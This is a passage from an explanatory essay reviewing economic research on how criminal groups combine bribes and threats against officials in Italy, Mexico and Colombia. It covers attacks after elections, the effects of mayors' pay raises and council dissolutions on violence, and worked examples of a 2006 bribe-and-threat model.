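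He used this to explain why two crackdowns had opposite results. Felipe Calderón, who became Mexico's president in December 2006, sent the army against all the cartels without distinction, and killings between cartels and the state rose about tenfold. InSight Crime's *Can Governments Deter Violence Committed by Crime Groups?* reports that Lessing considers the lack of conditionality a key reason the violence there kept escalating. In Rio, armed clashes had grown worse during years of raids. From 2008 the state occupied favelas with large forces but gave some respite to traffickers who did not resist, and violence between gangs and the police fell by about two thirds.

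The cases of Rio and Mexico can't settle the question. Rio's new policy brought many more police as well as more conditionality, and Mexico's cartels were also fighting each other, which accounted for 88% of drug-related killings. Lessing said it was hard to tell how much of the violence in Mexico was meant to lower bribes and how much was resistance to capture. He pointed out that attacks on the state had little connection with drug seizures, as one would expect if the aim was to pressure the police. Bribes do not appear in the data, so nobody has directly observed the bargaining that the theory describes.

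In Mexico, pressure from the state also seems to help turn bribery into murder. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe (2023), in *Why are Mexican politicians being assassinated?*, recorded over 500 political assassinations between 2000 and 2021, including those of 99 sitting mayors. In towns where at least one mayor had been assassinated, each additional arrest of a member of organised crime multiplied the expected number of sitting mayors killed by 2.2. Criminal groups left banners warning state governors to stop interfering or more mayors would die, which fits Ríos's argument that mayors are killed for decisions made by higher levels of government. Homicide rates, which earlier researchers had used as a sign of fighting between cartels, made almost no difference, though they are a crude measure of rivalry. Candidates ran a higher risk near oil pipelines, from which cartels steal fuel, and there the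 motive seems to have been control of the next town government. The estimate for arrests is less reliable than it looks. To isolate the effect of arrests, Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe used factors such as American drug prices, which should affect how many traffickers the state arrests. But high drug prices also make a town more worth fighting over, and could lead to a mayor's death without any arrest.

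## 2015 to 2026: tests in Italian and Mexican towns

Testing the models requires many officials who do similar work under the same laws, with some in much more danger than others. Italy comes close to this. It has about 8,000 towns, each with an elected mayor and council, and three old criminal organisations with known home regions: the Mafia in Sicily, the Camorra in Campania and the 'Ndrangheta in Calabria. Towns normally vote every five years, but not all at once, so researchers can compare a town that has just held an election with one that has not. Town governments control things that criminals want, such as contracts for waste collection and public works, building permits, and property that the state has confiscated from the mafias.

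### The Avviso Pubblico record

Since 2010 Avviso Pubblico, an association of Italian public administrators that has promoted lawful government since 1996, has also given researchers a yearly record of attacks on officials. Its volunteers search the national and local press every day for attacks on politicians and public officials, and add cases that people report to them directly. *Mafia, Elections and Violence against Politicians* (Daniele and Dipoppa, 2016) turned four years of these reports into a dataset of 1,111 attacks when no official figures existed.

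Only two of the 1,111 attacks were murders, so counting murders alone would miss almost all of them. Two thirds were threatening letters or fires, mostly at politicians' cars or public buildings. There were also 67 physical assaults, 50 fires at politicians' homes, and 34 bombings of homes or town halls. Mayors were the victims in 28% of cases.

Daniele and Dipoppa left 2012 out of the record because the volunteers had searched the internet afterwards for that year instead of following the news daily, and had found only 47 attacks, about a sixth of the usual number. The attackers rarely come to trial, so it is usually unclear who they were. The three mafia regions had 57% of the attacks, which suggests that the mafias were behind many of them. But Sardinia also had an above-average number, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed a local tradition of private revenge. Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo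 (2023), in *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, say that the police generally confirm the attacks and that the reports identify which attacks are known only from the victim.

The most serious gap is the lack of data on officials who give in. A councillor who complies with a threatening letter has little reason to tell a journalist. A town with no recorded attacks may therefore be safe, or its officials may all be obeying threats, as the 2006 model implies.

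### Murders before national elections

The early models begin with an official already in office, but a mafia that prefers one party can also use violence to keep the other out. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018) studied this second use in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*. From 1946 to 1993 the Sicilian Mafia supported factions of the Christian Democrats, who led every governing coalition, against the Communists and other left-wing parties.

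In their model, the party that the mafia opposes has to decide how hard to campaign without knowing whether the mafia is strong or weak. Campaigning against a strong mafia is more dangerous, so the party campaigns less if it thinks the mafia is strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the party would win 80% of the vote if it thought the mafia was weak and 60% if it thought the mafia was strong. Looking strong is then worth 20 points of the vote to the mafia. If each point is worth 1 and each unit of violence costs a weak mafia a half, a weak mafia would use up to 40 units to pass as strong. A strong mafia, for which each unit costs a third, can prove its strength by using 40 units, which costs it about 13 and gains it 20.

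Alesina and colleagues compiled a list of 452 people whom the Sicilian Mafia killed between 1945 and 2013, leaving out its own members. In the year before a national election, the Mafia killed about one more politician, party worker or trade unionist than at other times, compared with an average of 0.7 a year over the whole period. Murders of police officers, magistrates and entrepreneurs did not rise significantly. The finding depends on only about fifty political deaths in 69 years, so a few more murders at other times would have weakened it.

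They also compared homicide rates across Italy back to 1887. Before national elections, the rate in the three mafia regions rose by about 1.5 per 100,000 people compared with the rest of the country. Under Fascism, when elections were meaningless, it did not rise. From 1946 to 1992, when parties won seats in proportion to their votes, the rise was larger when the national contest between the two main parties was closer. These rates include every kind of killing, but ordinary crime does not easily explain the pattern.

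The murders seem to have changed votes. One additional political murder in a Sicilian town in the year before an election was associated with a fall of about 2.4 percentage points in the Left's vote share there. The best-known case is the massacre at Portella della Ginestra on 1 May 1947, days after the Left had won Sicily's regional election, when gunmen fired on peasants celebrating Labour Day and killed eleven people. In the national election the following April, the Left's share in Sicily fell from 30.4% to 20.9%.

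The massacre probably accounts for only part of that fall. Alesina and colleagues estimate that the Left lost about 7 points in places next to the site and about 4 in places 100 kilometres away. Something other than distance from the massacre must have reduced the Left's vote across the island, although fear may also have spread that far.

They also counted how often members of parliament elected in Sicily mentioned the Mafia and similar organisations in 8,833 speeches between 1948 and 2008, treating these mentions as a sign of willingness to oppose organised crime. For each additional political murder during the preceding election campaign, MPs made about 0.09 fewer mentions per thousand words, from an average of 0.53. For MPs of the Left, the estimated fall was about 0.18, from an average of 0.83. Every MP in a given parliament faced the same number of earlier murders, so these estimates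 depend on differences between only fourteen parliaments.

They found a similar contrast over shorter periods. In the two weeks after a Mafia killing, MPs of the Left mentioned the Mafia much more than usual if the victim was outside politics, but about as often as usual if the victim was a politician or party worker. Fear explains this better than bribery does, because the Left was the side the Mafia was attacking. The speeches therefore support the prediction in *Capture by Threat* that threats make even honest politicians do less of what the public needs, though talking about the Mafia is only a rough measure of fighting it.

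### Attacks after local elections

Daniele and Dipoppa asked whether criminals attack local politicians before an election, to change the result, or afterwards, to influence the winners. They divided the year before and the year after each town's election into 30-day periods and compared the risk of an attack between periods, allowing for the town, the month and the year.

In the first 30 days after an election, the risk rose in the three mafia regions compared with the rest of Italy. There was no similar rise before the vote. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

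| Attacks included | All towns | New government | Government re-elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +9.0 | +15.5 | −4.2 |
| Only those other people could see, such as arson | +12.8 | +22.0 | −2.9 |

The figures for re-elected governments are not statistically distinguishable from zero. About a third of the 9-point difference came from a fall in attacks in the rest of Italy, so the rise in the mafia regions was closer to 6 points. The sample includes only towns that had at least one attack, so the rise is much larger than it would be for an average town.

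The timing makes sense for a group that wants favours, because a new mayor chooses the members of the town's executive within days of taking office and must present a programme within 45 days. The rise in attacks largely faded after three months. Mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so some towns have to change government regardless of what voters or criminals want. Daniele and Dipoppa found a rise in attacks in those towns too, but the estimate was less certain because there were only 97 of them.

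The result is more fragile when they measure the mafia's presence differently. It holds for the five provinces with the most mafia activity, but disappears when the group is widened to the top ten, fifteen or twenty. They conclude that criminals can influence politicians in this way only where they are most powerful. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on a small part of the country.

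These attacks fit the idea that criminals make their offer soon after an official gains power. A re-elected mayor has probably already made a deal with the local group or shown that he won't. But a burnt car in the first month could be either a threat that comes with the offer or a punishment for refusing it. Of the 22 mayors who were attacked more than once, only four suffered a more serious attack after a milder one. If most of the later attacks had been punishments for ignoring earlier threats, more of them would probably have been worse.

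The data don't show whether criminals also buy votes, and Daniele and Dipoppa did not rule it out. Criminals could buy votes peacefully before the election, then use violence to make the winner keep the bargain.

Alesina and colleagues suggested why their results might differ from these. About 75% of local politicians in 2014 belonged to lists that existed in only one town, so a mafia may not know where they stand until they take office. The positions of national parties are well known, and members of parliament are harder to reach once they have police protection and spend most of their time in Rome. But Alesina and colleagues found no rise in political murders before Sicily's regional elections, even though the same parties had contested the 1947 election. The mafias may care less about regional governments, which do not make criminal law. Alesina and colleagues also counted murders over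 many decades, while the other study counted mostly threats and arson over four years.

There is therefore good evidence from Italian towns for the prediction that criminals put pressure on officials in office. The economist Melissa Dell's 2015 study also found that drug-related violence in Mexico increased after mayors from the party behind the war on drugs took office. The models do not rule out violence before elections, but they do not explain it.

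### Who serves when office is dangerous

The 2006 model predicts that able people will avoid public office if they expect threats. Researchers usually test this using politicians' education, which is easier to observe than what the politicians could earn in private jobs.

Italy's national government can dissolve a town council that it believes organised crime has infiltrated. Daniele and Geys (2015), in *Organised crime, institutions and political quality*, used data from more than 1,500 southern Italian towns between 1985 and 2011. They found that the average education of local politicians rose significantly after dissolutions, as the model predicts if the intervention reduced criminals' power over officials.

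But dissolving a council also removes politicians who may have owed their seats to the mafia, and it alerts voters to the problem. Albertini and Ghisletta (2024), who count 386 dismissed councils between 1991 and 2024, describe the political turnover that followed as "demand-driven". In election studies, this usually means that voters or parties chose differently, whereas the 2006 model is about who is willing to stand. Better-educated people may always have been willing to stand but unable to win while the mafia controlled the votes.

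Murders of politicians provide a more direct test of the effect of danger. *Strike one to educate one hundred* (Daniele 2019) compares Italian towns before and after criminal organisations killed a local politician. After a murder, the education and skills of elected politicians fell sharply in that town and in nearby towns. An earlier version, with data from 1985 to 2012, found the fall among politicians elected for the first time, who had decided to stand knowing about the danger.

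Nearby towns had not lost a politician of their own, so the effect there supports the 2005 model's idea that people judge the danger from what a group has done to others. But murders do not happen at random. A mafia may kill a politician while it is taking over an area, and its own candidates may then win because voters are afraid. Data on who won cannot show whether more capable people stopped standing for office.

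Gianmarco Daniele worked on both studies that support the prediction, and they cover much the same region and years. Alesina and colleagues found that violence before elections had no effect on the education of Sicily's members of parliament and only very small effects on their age and experience. National politicians may be harder to deter because they have better protection and more to gain from office.

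The evidence therefore supports the prediction for Italian local politics, but not for the national parliament. It is stronger on the fall in the quality of elected politicians than on the model's explanation for it. No study has measured what potential candidates could have earned elsewhere and then observed them decide not to run because of a threat.

### Attacks on women in office

Threats could also affect who serves if some people are threatened more than others. Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo used twelve years of Avviso Pubblico's reports to compare towns where a woman narrowly beat a man for mayor with towns where a man narrowly beat a woman. The winners were similar in seventeen other characteristics, but attackers targeted the women about three times as often. The gap remained when the researchers excluded attacks that the victims had reported to the police themselves.

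Daniele and colleagues argued that most of the gap comes from hostility to women in power rather than from their policies. The gap was largest where women already held many political posts. Narrowly elected women spent public money much as men did, and official corruption charges gave little sign that they were more honest. Attacks by organised crime did not explain the gap. The argument depends partly on not finding differences in policy, and the available measures may miss a mayor who quietly refuses a mafia's request.

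Women who were attacked were less likely to run for mayor again than men who were attacked. The difference was large enough that, without the attacks, the women in the sample would have stayed in politics at the same rate as the men. This is evidence that danger drives people out of office, but not that it drives out the most able. The finding also complicates the 2006 model, in which a given threat deters everyone equally.

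Baraldi, Immordino and colleagues (2023), in *An Unintended Consequence of Gender Balance Laws*, explained attacks in nearly the opposite way. They studied a 2012 law that let voters in towns of more than 5,000 people choose two council candidates if one was a man and the other a woman. They used Italy's five self-governing regions, where the law did not apply, as a comparison. In towns of 5,000 to 15,000 people, the law raised the probability of at least one attack by 1.77 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.1%. Comparing towns just above and just below 5,000 people gave similar results.

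To explain this, they adapted the 2006 model by assuming that women are more honest than men, so women lose more by yielding. In their version, honest colleagues also make bribing anyone riskier, so the mafia relies more on threats against both men and women. Attacks on men did increase too, which would be hard to explain by hostility to women alone.

Other results fit a mafia explanation less well. The rise did not come mainly from the regions with the most mafia activity. The model predicts harsher punishments, but the data show more frequent attacks. Daniele and colleagues also found little sign that women mayors were less corrupt, although Baraldi and colleagues studied councils rather than mayors.

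The gender law provides at best indirect evidence that criminals turn to violence when bribery becomes harder. Later studies of mayors' pay and dissolved councils test this more directly. Both studies also give reason for caution about using attacks to measure offers that officials refused, because some attackers probably wanted a woman out of office and had no favour to ask of her.

### Mexican towns that lost a mayor

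The 2006 paper also suggested a vicious circle, in which threats lead to weaker officials and weaker government, which make further threats easier to make. Lee's *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity*, a draft dated February 2026, tests part of this circle in Mexico. At least 85 of the more than 15,000 people who have served as mayor there since 2000 have been assassinated.

Towns where criminals kill mayors differ from safer towns in many ways, so Lee compared them with towns where a mayor survived an attempt unhurt, since whether a gunman succeeds is partly luck. Lee found the attempts in online newspaper articles and compared the towns' finances and staff before and after the attacks.

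Over the six years after an assassination, tax revenue was about 29% lower than in towns where the mayor had survived. Grants from higher levels of government, which depend partly on local taxes, were about 11% lower. Construction's share of spending rose by 5.5 percentage points, while spending on basic operations and on the bodies that provide local services fell by about 40%.

Lee attributed most of this to the sudden loss of the mayor rather than to the violence itself. The effects were smaller when the comparison towns had also lost their mayor for a time, including for reasons other than violence. They were largest when the mayor died in the last year of a three-year term or belonged to a minority party with weak political connections. A deputy usually takes over for the rest of the term, sometimes with little support. Changes in the town's staff came too gradually to explain the immediate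 fall in revenue, and Lee found no significant change in crime, economic activity or migration out of the town.

This finding supports the claim that violence against officials weakens government, but not the 2006 model's explanation that worse people take office. Lee also found no sign that changes in security spending or federal police deployment explained the results. Nobody has yet shown that the weaker towns became easier to threaten, which would be needed to show that violence and weak government reinforce each other.

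The extra construction might reflect capture, since cartels are known to seek building contracts. But Lee's figures are totals for each town, so they do not show who received the money. A new mayor might also favour construction because voters can see it.

The comparison has two other limits. First, a mayor may survive because he had better guards, and a town that can protect its mayor may also be better at collecting taxes. Second, a mayor who survives has still been warned, and if the attack makes him give in, his town may also suffer. Comparing the two groups of towns would then understate the total damage. The estimates measure the effect of losing a mayor in a town already under threat, and leave out the effect of the threat itself.

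### The price of a bribe

The central claim of the 2006 model, that a threat lowers the price of a bribe, remains untested. None of these studies has data on the size of bribes. Researchers can count burnt cars and killed politicians, but bribes leave little trace in Italy and Mexico, as in Colombia.

Criminal investigations identify some suspects but seldom reveal the terms of the deal. Between 1983 and 1993, for example, Italian prosecutors investigated eleven members of parliament as active members of criminal organisations. All eleven belonged to the Christian Democrats or their allies, which is some evidence of which parties the mafias worked with, but not of what a favour cost.

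Even reliable figures for bribes would be hard to interpret. A fair test would compare the bribes that threatened and unthreatened officials took for the same favour, allowing for each official's risk of being caught and qualms about taking a bribe. Small bribes in mafia areas could be due to weak courts instead of threats, since an official who expects no investigation will also accept less.

The related claim that threats make corruption more common is almost as hard to test, because researchers would need to know how many officials gave in. Courts and police find only some of them, and they may find fewest where threats work best.

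In Sicily the bribe was often votes rather than money. Some prominent Christian Democrats accepted the Mafia's help in winning elections and, once elected, used their influence to keep the police and courts away from its business. Those votes could be worth more than cash to a politician who needed them to keep his seat, and there is no obvious way to measure how much less the Mafia had to offer because of its violence.

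## 2023 to 2026: what happens to violence when bribery is made harder

In the 2006 model, when bribery becomes harder, fewer groups seek favours, but those that still seek them make harsher threats. Two studies of Italian towns have tested this using Avviso Pubblico's record of attacks. One found that violence rose after the state paid officials more, and the other found that it fell after the state dissolved councils with ties to the mafia.

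### The advice to pay officials more

Economists, including Gary Becker and George Stigler in 1974, have long told governments to pay officials well if they want honest ones. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) gives the usual reasons. Good pay may attract more honest people, gives officials more to lose in a scandal, and reduces their need for bribes. The evidence was mixed, and a study of mayors in Peru found that higher pay made local government worse.

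A mafia whose bribe fails can offer more money, give up, or turn to violence, such as burning the official's car. The advice to pay officials more assumes only the first two options. The title *Plata y Plomo* replaces the "or" in the cartels' offer with "and", because a better-paid official may get both the salary and the violence.

### Towns on either side of 5,000 residents

Italian law sets the pay of mayors and their cabinets by the town's population at the last census. During the study, mayors of towns with just over 5,000 residents earned €2,511 a month before tax, 28.6% more than the €1,953 earned by mayors just below that line. The other cabinet members, whom the mayor appoints, earned about €391 just below the line and €1,256 just above it.

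Towns of 4,900 and 5,100 people are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in attacks at the line probably comes from the rules that change there. Pulejo and Querubín used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, on about 1,100 towns within roughly 1,400 residents of the line. Of thirty town characteristics from before the raise, only the number of foreign residents differed at the line, and one difference could easily be chance. They found no sign that towns had inflated their census counts to qualify for higher pay.

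They started with 3,051 attacks on officials between 2014 and 2020 and removed those by ordinary citizens angry about a service or a refused benefit. That left 2,464 attacks that they attributed to criminals. Just under half were threats, and only one was a murder.

The published version came out in February 2026. *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (American Economic Association, 2026) reports that members of the executive in towns just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack than those just below it. The spread in the data implies that about one town in twenty below the line had such an attack in those seven years, so the risk more than doubled. But the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points.

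The rise came mainly from Calabria, Campania and Sicily. In slides for the published version, Pulejo and Querubín show that the effect elsewhere was about a fifth as large, relative to the normal variation in attacks, and may have been zero. This fits a mafia explanation, but the estimate for the three regions uses only 187 towns.

Mayors accounted for most of the rise. Their risk went up by 5.3 points, against 1.8 points for the rest of the cabinet, an estimate that could also be zero. Yet the other members got the larger pay raise, both in euros and as a percentage, so the size of the raise does not predict the increase in risk. Pulejo and Querubín attribute this to criminals concentrating on whoever has the most power, which is reasonable, since mayors appoint the staff who design contracts.

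### Whether better pay made officials more honest

If the attacks were a response to refusals, better-paid officials should have refused more often. Pulejo and Querubín looked for signs of this in more than half a million public contracts from 2013 to 2020, focusing on three practices that help mafia firms.

Officials can help a favoured firm by valuing a contract just below a threshold where stricter rules begin. Towns could award contracts worth less than €40,000 without competition. From €150,000 the police had to check bidders for links to organised crime, and above €200,000 towns could no longer use a quick form of negotiation. Officials can also invite few other firms to bid. A winning firm may pass work to subcontractors, a method mafia firms use to take their profit.

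In public works, where mafia firms are most active, fewer of the better-paid executives' contracts were just below the limits, and these executives invited about 23% more firms to bid. The share of their contracts with subcontractors was about 4 percentage points lower. There was no clear overall change for goods and services.

The results for each limit are less consistent. The improvement in public works came mostly at €40,000, with none at €150,000, where the police checks began. The improvement at €150,000 was in goods and services, where Pulejo and Querubín had expected no effect. Better-paid executives therefore seem to have allowed more competition, but not to have put more building contracts through anti-mafia checks. None of these practices proves that anyone took a bribe, since a mayor may also keep contracts small just to save time.

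A modest raise could plausibly matter. The mayor's raise was worth about €6,700 a year, while Italy's anti-corruption authority found that bribes in proven procurement cases from 2016 to 2019 were typically between €2,000 and €3,000, and occasionally as little as €50. Data on the size of bribes are rare, but these figures do not separate officials who faced threats from those who did not.

To find out why the officials behaved differently, Pulejo and Querubín then compared mayors on sixteen characteristics, including age, education and occupation. The only difference was that towns above the line were less likely to elect mayors backed by right-wing parties. These mayors placed more contracts just below the limits, which may explain part of the improvement, but criminals attacked them about as often as other mayors.

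The raise seems not to have changed who won office, although researchers cannot judge a mayor's honesty from their record. Earlier research on 1993 to 2001 had found that higher pay did attract better-educated mayors.

Fear of losing the next election did not explain this either. Mayors who could not stand again behaved much like those who could, except that they invited fewer extra firms. Pulejo and Querubín concluded that well-paid officials have less use for a bribe. To test this, they followed the same mayors before and after the 2011 census. Mayors above the line began placing fewer contracts just below the limits only after the raise. The evidence for the other two practices was weaker.

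If this explanation is right, it also helps explain the violence. Extra pay makes a bribe less tempting to officials, but it doesn't make a fire outside their house less frightening, so the group has more reason to use threats.

Pulejo and Querubín report in the abstract of their published article that the effects fade after three years. Mafias may have given up on officials who kept refusing, or the officials may have begun to give in. The second possibility is a real concern because the improvement in contracts faded along with the attacks. Towns also award few contracts in the final year of a term, when an executive's powers are limited, so mafias have less to gain from attacks.

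### Other rules that change at 5,000

Other rules change at this population threshold along with pay. Until 2013, certain national spending limits applied only to towns above it, so Pulejo and Querubín counted attacks from 2014. A different law required smaller towns to run some services jointly. When Pulejo and Querubín excluded every town that belonged to a joint body, the effect grew to 9.3 points.

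Larger towns also needed more experienced auditors, who took up their posts at different times. Counting only attacks before the new auditors arrived gave a rise of 1.8 points. That estimate uses less than a third of the attacks and is barely distinguishable from zero, so it is weak evidence that the auditors were not the cause.

The 2012 law on male and female council candidates is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Baraldi, Immordino and colleagues had already attributed a jump in attacks at the 5,000-resident threshold to that law. Pulejo and Querubín replied that councillors, who received €18 a session on both sides of the threshold, suffered no more attacks above it. But if honest councillors make it riskier to bribe anyone, as Baraldi and colleagues argued, the mafia might attack the mayor instead.

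The two studies may offer different explanations for some of the same attacks. The gender study's comparison with exempt regions suggests the law was the cause, while the lack of any effect on councillors suggests it was pay. Both rules may have contributed. Which one did matters a great deal to a government deciding what to pay its mayors, but less for testing the 2006 model, because both rules would have caused violence by making officials harder to bribe.

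### Councils that the state dissolved

When Italy's government dissolves a town council over ties to organised crime, outside commissioners run the town for 12 to 24 months until new elections. *Neutralizing the tentacles of organized crime* (Baraldi, Papagni and Stimolo, 2024) studied attacks on politicians after such dissolutions in Calabria, Campania, Apulia and Sicily from 2010 to 2019.

The study compared the change in attacks in towns whose councils were dissolved with the change over the same years in towns that kept their councils. This comparison works only if attacks in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did before the dissolutions. Violence can itself prompt an investigation, and a later fall might be just a return to normal, so the study left out 22 towns where the official reports had mentioned violence against politicians. The method could use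 only towns with at least one attack, which left 319 towns and 57 dissolutions.

Attacks fell by about 55% overall compared with the other towns. They were 81% lower in the first year, largely because there were no elected politicians to attack. They were still 72% lower in the second year, by which time most towns had elected a new council, and about 54% lower in the third. The difference had almost disappeared by the fourth year, but attacks were again 61% to 73% lower in the fifth to seventh years.

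Baraldi and colleagues think that the clans increased violence to win back control, and stopped when they found that it did not benefit them. This is possible, but the evidence for the later years is thin because the data end in 2019, so only towns dissolved by 2012 can be followed for seven years.

Attacks also fell in towns that bordered a dissolved one, starting about three years later. Baraldi and colleagues found no such fall across all towns within 20, 30 or 40 kilometres, and found no effect even on the immediate neighbours when they used a newer statistical method. They left these neighbours out of the main estimates because towns that benefit make a poor comparison. Neither method suggests that the clans moved their violence to neighbouring towns.

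Their main explanation is that dissolution brought in different politicians. Earlier studies had found that councils elected after a dissolution were younger and better educated, with more women and newcomers. These councils also moved money away from construction and waste, two sectors that mafias favour. Dissolving a council for reasons unrelated to the mafia had no effect on attacks, so the disruption itself was not the cause.

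More police might also explain the fall in attacks. Baraldi and colleagues argue against this because attacks on officials outside the town government did not clearly decline. But the estimated fall for those officials was about 31%, compared with 45% for the town's own politicians and buildings. Given the margins of error, that difference is too small to rule out policing as an explanation.

To check that officials had not begun giving in, Baraldi and colleagues excluded towns whose councils the state had dissolved more than once, and the result held. This check excludes only towns where the state noticed that the clans had returned. Better evidence comes from other studies, which found that towns collected more tax and broke procurement rules less often after a dissolution. Both findings would be surprising if the clans were back in charge.

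### Why the two results can both be right

Baraldi and colleagues pointed out that violence can rise or fall in the 2006 model when bribery becomes harder. In the model's worked example, where half of officials are corruptible and yielding costs an official 100, the group offers a bribe of 50 and threatens harm equal to 50. If officials get a raise worth 100, and those who yield have a one in five chance of losing it, the cost of yielding rises by 20 to 120.

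The group responds by offering 60 and threatening 60. Each costs 36 to deliver, so the entry threshold rises from 50 to 72. A group with 60 at stake gives up, while one with 200 at stake carries on and does more harm to anyone who refuses.

Whether total violence rises depends on how many groups have a lot to gain. The table assumes a hundred groups, each facing one official, with gains spread evenly between zero and the largest gain.

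| Largest gain | Cost of yielding | Active groups | Punishments | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 83 | 42 | 2,083 |
| 300 | 120 | 76 | 38 | 2,280 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 120 | 28 | 14 | 840 |

The raise increases total harm by about 9% when the largest gain is 300, but cuts it by a third when the largest gain is 100. It leaves total harm unchanged when the largest gain is about 182.

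The number of punishments falls in both cases, whereas Pulejo and Querubín found more attacks. Their result fits the model if a group varies how often it attacks rather than how severely. If every attack does harm of 100, a threat of 60 means attacking six in ten officials who refuse, instead of five in ten for a threat of 50. With gains of up to 300, attacks would rise from about 21 to 23. The raise may also make more officials refuse, which would increase punishments if most groups had enough at stake to stay active.

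A rise from 21 to 23 is far less than the doubling in Italy. In the model, even if every group stayed active, harm would rise only in proportion to the cost of yielding, so the mayor's pay raise would have to double that cost to double the harm. It might, because the bribes are so small. The raise is worth about €33,500 over a five-year term, and a one in ten chance of losing it adds €3,350 to the cost of yielding, more than a typical bribe. But the original cost of yielding is unknown and can't be inferred from the bribe, because any threat would have pushed the bribe below that cost.

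Dissolving a council also makes officials harder to corrupt, but it reduces what the mafia can gain. Commissioners cut public investment, and the new politicians spend less in the sectors that the clans want. In an example with invented numbers, if the largest gain falls from 300 to 100 while the cost of yielding rises from 100 to 120, total harm falls from 2,083 to 840, or by 60%. The closeness to the actual 55% means little, but the example shows that a large enough cut in the gain can outweigh the pressure to use more violence.

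Raising officials' pay does not change a town's budget, which would explain why it had the opposite effect from a dissolution. The comparison cannot prove this, because a dissolution also removes every politician at once and shows the clans that the state is watching. Neither study includes a town where the money at stake was cut but the officials stayed the same.

### Pay, protection and smaller stakes

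Measures against corruption can target the bribe, the threat or the gain, and the table applies each kind to the worked example. "Protection" means anything that makes it four times as expensive to punish an official, such as guards or serious investigation of arson. "Checks on money" means anything that makes bribes four times as expensive.

| Measure | Punishment threatened | Entry threshold |
|---|---|---|
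| None | 50 | 50 |
| Higher pay (cost of yielding 120) | 60 | 72 |
| Checks on money | 80 | 80 |
| Protection | 20 | 80 |
| Higher pay and protection | 24 | 115 |
| Smaller stakes | 50 | 50 |

Higher pay and checks on money both reduce corruption, but they put the officials who still face a threat in more danger. In this example, protecting officials reduces corruption as much as checks on money do, and it makes the remaining threats milder. A government that raises pay can cancel the extra danger by making it 40% more expensive for the group to punish officials. Pulejo and Querubín likewise concluded that governments that raise officials' pay should also protect them.

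The average mayor probably still gains from the raise. Over the seven years of the study, the raise was worth about €47,000 before tax, while attacks on mayors rose by 0.11 to 0.13 per town. A mayor would be worse off only if they valued avoiding one attack, usually a threat or damage to property, at around €400,000 or more. That figure would be lower for mayors in Calabria, Campania and Sicily, who face a larger rise in risk.

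Neither study directly tested whether protecting officials prevents attacks. National politicians are well guarded and relatively safe, but this is weak evidence that protection works, because town politicians also decide more of the contracts that mafias want. Publicity may help too. The effect of higher pay on attacks was about half as large in towns with a local newspaper or other news outlet, though the difference could be due to chance.

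Guarding public buildings would not prevent most intimidation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Public Alert Report*, 84% of the intimidation recorded in Italy in 2025 was aimed at officials personally, and the rest at targets such as town halls, public vehicles or officials' relatives. Immunity from prosecution does not stop arson, and a mayor cannot be anonymous like some of Colombia's judges, because voters have to know who the candidates are.

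Reducing the stakes leaves fewer groups active, but the threats from those that remain are no milder. Italy could reduce the stakes without dissolving councils by requiring open competition for smaller contracts, lowering the contract value above which police check bidders, or moving large contracts to a body outside the town. Dissolution is much harsher, since residents lose their elected council for up to two years and see less public investment.

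Transferring decisions to commissioners does not seem to have transferred the danger to them. Baraldi and colleagues counted only 12 attacks on politicians while commissioners were in charge, and none was against a commissioner. Commissioners come from outside the area and soon leave, so a clan may see little point in frightening one. They also control smaller budgets for public works, so a clan has less to demand from them.

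## Bribes with no threat behind them

A threat lowers the bribe a group has to pay for a favour, makes the official deliver after he has taken the money, and keeps him from reporting the offer. The 2006 model works out the effect on the price and assumes that an official who takes the bribe grants the favour. A payer who can't hurt anyone, whether a company, a foreign government or an AI system, has to achieve all three by other means.

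### Paying the full price

In the running example, where half of officials are corruptible, taking away the group's gunmen doubles both the bribe and the entry threshold, from 50 to 100. Officials are also no longer worse off for holding office.

How much corruption remains depends on how much the favours are worth. The table again assumes a hundred groups, each facing one official, with gains spread evenly between zero and the largest gain.

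| Largest gain | Favours granted with bribes and threats | Favours granted for money alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 200 | about 37 | 25 |
| 1,000 | about 47 | 45 |

Disarming the groups ends the corruption only when the favours are small. When the favours are large, it stops people getting hurt but otherwise changes little, because a rich payer with a great deal at stake can still buy almost everything an armed one could. Without threats, though, the payer has to offer larger bribes.

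Measures that make officials harder to bribe are also safer when the group paying the bribe is unarmed. The Italian mafias seem to have responded to such measures by threatening more harm, but an unarmed group can only offer more money. If better pay raises the cost of yielding from 100 to 120, the group has to raise its bribe to 120, and the threshold rises from 100 to 144. This holds only if the group, unlike the Cali cartel, really has no means of violence.

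Voters can also raise the price of a bribe. *Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025) models elections in which some politicians are idealists who never take bribes and the rest are corrupt. Idealists sometimes turn corrupt in office. Voters learn which kind they have elected, but they only sometimes catch a politician taking a particular bribe, and they lose something by replacing him.

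Voters in this model never remove an honest politician, but they have much less control over a corrupt one. On election day they can't undo the bribes he has taken, so they only compare the cost of replacing him with the chance that his successor will be an idealist. Whether he keeps his seat doesn't depend on what he did, so he takes every bribe. If voters can commit in advance to removing only politicians they catch taking bribes, and the cost of replacement is neither too low nor too high, he turns down small bribes so that he is still in office when a large one is offered.

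Suppose bribes are equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, the politician values his next term at 90% of the present one, and voters catch one bribe in five. The formula in *Corrupt Voting* implies that he refuses any bribe below about 36. If voters catch half of all bribes, he refuses any below about 52. Better detection can still leave voters worse off, because a promise to remove everyone they catch may make them pay for too many replacements. The model doesn't include threats, which would weaken voters' influence over him. A politician who would refuse a bribe of 30 to protect his seat may take it if refusing is dangerous.

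### Getting the favour after paying for it

An official can take the money and do nothing, because no court will enforce a bribe and the payer can hardly complain to the police. An official who means to cheat also avoids most of the cost of yielding, so he will accept almost any offer, and the payer cannot tell from his eagerness whether he will deliver. If only two in three of those who accept go on to grant the favour, the group pays an average of one and a half bribes per favour, and the threshold in the example rises from 100 to 150. Traffickers deal with this problem by killing officials who cheat, as in Ríos's model of Mexican mayors.

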